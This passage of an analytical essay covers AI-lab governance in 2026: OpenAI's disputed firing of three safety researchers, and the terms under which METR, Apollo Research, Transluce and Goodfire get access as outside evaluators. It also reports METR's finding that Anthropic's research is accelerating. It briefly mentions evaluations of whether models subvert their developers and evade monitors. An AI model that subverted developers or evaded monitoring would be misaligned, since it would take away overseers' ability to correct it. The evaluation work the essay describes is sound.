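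The researchers describe three different explanations. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He said the company had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal on readable reasoning, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately.

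Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the 9 October response from OpenAI's research leaders. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem.

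The main dispute is over what information, if any, the researchers mishandled. OpenAI has not publicly identified any such information, and the three say they never received a written explanation. It is also unclear how far Balesni's permission extended and whether the researchers' advocacy made managers less willing to forgive a breach.

The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were a pretext. OpenAI has a fair point about Signal, since its January policy lists using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is probably true, but using them also deleted evidence that could have cleared him. But three people who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs together and were given three different reasons, so it is easy to see why colleagues would be nervous.

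OpenAI's handling of the decision is easier to criticise. Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and research leaders published the company's defence. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the SSC, or anyone else outside management, reviewed the case first. An independent review before the dismissals would have protected OpenAI too, because it could now cite a judgement other than its own. The House Democrats have asked what the three shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

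The dispute had a precedent in OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's statements of support for open discussion will not undo the damage, since any company would make them, and that it needs to make some sacrifice to show staff that speaking up is safe.

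Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' letter to the board and safety groups, in which they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and executives. They also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. This is their most useful request, whoever is right about the dismissals, because an employee who has to guess what is allowed will probably say nothing, and an outside assessor then learns only what the company chose to provide.

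### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR staff employee-like access. Until then METR had mostly worked from material that Anthropic sent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had used in an earlier review: a copy of the report that included five passages hidden from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is a good deal of evidence, but a reviewer who relies on what the company sends has to know what to ask.

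CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

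Anthropic also told its staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture. A short list of forbidden subjects is much easier to follow than a general warning about sensitive information, and might have prevented some of the argument at OpenAI.

METR's access resembles that of the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but METR has less authority. Anthropic chose METR, and nothing announced so far would stop it from ending the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

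METR's terms are also unusual at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions, but get less information than METR.

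Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators with no equity in it and no financial or operational dependence on it. These criteria may be difficult to meet. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that has had a large commercial partnership with the company since December 2025. Accenture may do careful work, but its reports on Anthropic would carry less weight than METR's. METR has a smaller conflict, since it has accepted free use of companies' models.

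### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The assessors may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and delays before publication.

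| Assessor and company | Scope | Contact with staff | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff should share information, with listed exceptions | Narrow, and METR can challenge them publicly | No company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether monitors would notice; four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which may explain the limits of the work |
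| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a wider test of monitors is not yet settled | None specified | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests; six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 | Researchers who can explain the tests | Confidential information | Nothing about models used only internally |
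| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The terms are weakest on contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The rule may be meant to prevent leaks, but it means that an employee with a complaint about the head of research could not use Apollo as a confidential route. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

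Under terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because readers can at least see where the company would not answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's freedom to describe its own limits as an essential part of the agreement.

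The ban on publishing Transluce's results about models used only internally is a more serious problem. The public learns about a released model from its users, but an assessor's report could be the only public source of information about a model that never leaves the company. OpenAI may have a legitimate secret to protect, but it could allow Transluce to publish the faults it finds without describing the model.

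Goodfire's role is useful but does little for accountability. It will mostly help OpenAI's researchers understand their own training runs, work that thezvi likens to contracting. Goodfire appears to value its independence, since it reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion.

### Altman's September promise

After Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators, Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that in his last week at the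 company he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims.

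A team with four months and four claims to test will probably produce clearer results than one with an open-ended assignment, and Apollo's claims are good ones. A first attempt at sharing secrets with four organisations may also justify some caution. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced broader terms with METR a month earlier, and METR works at both companies. OpenAI also does not explain in its reply why the terms differ from what Altman promised.

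The more important difference is what the assessors may examine. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR can report on practices and incidents at Anthropic. At OpenAI, it wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, including internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was smaller. The projects may reveal a good deal about OpenAI's models, but they would not show who let the June test continue or whether the SAG saw a particular warning. The auditors required by the White House accord and, from 2028, by Illinois law may have to ask those questions.

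### METR's findings on acceleration

Within three weeks of gaining access at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It published the estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

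The estimate covers only tasks with clear goals, so it does not show that research as a whole is moving twice as fast. Choosing what to study may have sped up much less. Faster progress on these tasks still affects how well Anthropic's leadership can oversee its models. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and at twice the pace, six months covers as much improvement on these tasks as a year did before. Even on the same schedule, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would in effect be reading about older models.

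Some staff argued for a higher risk level during Anthropic's internal process for the August report, so METR may not have been the first to think the report too mild. But METR could publish its view without permission from anyone involved in approving the report, which no employee could easily do.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, since data on how much AI helps with each part of research would be useful to any competitor, and faster progress elsewhere could itself increase the risk. The redactions also mean that readers have to take the size of the estimate largely on trust. METR has a good record, but readers cannot check whether another careful analyst would have reached the same figure.

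Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing more by showing the complete evidence to the trustees, who have a right to regular briefings, and to a second evaluator that had no part in the estimate. METR would also be a stronger check if it could give the board its unredacted findings directly, since directors don't need a version that is safe for competitors to read.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, though the company did not credit it. Crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a mandatory outside review of a Risk Report, so Anthropic will find it harder to argue that its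 next report falls outside that rule.
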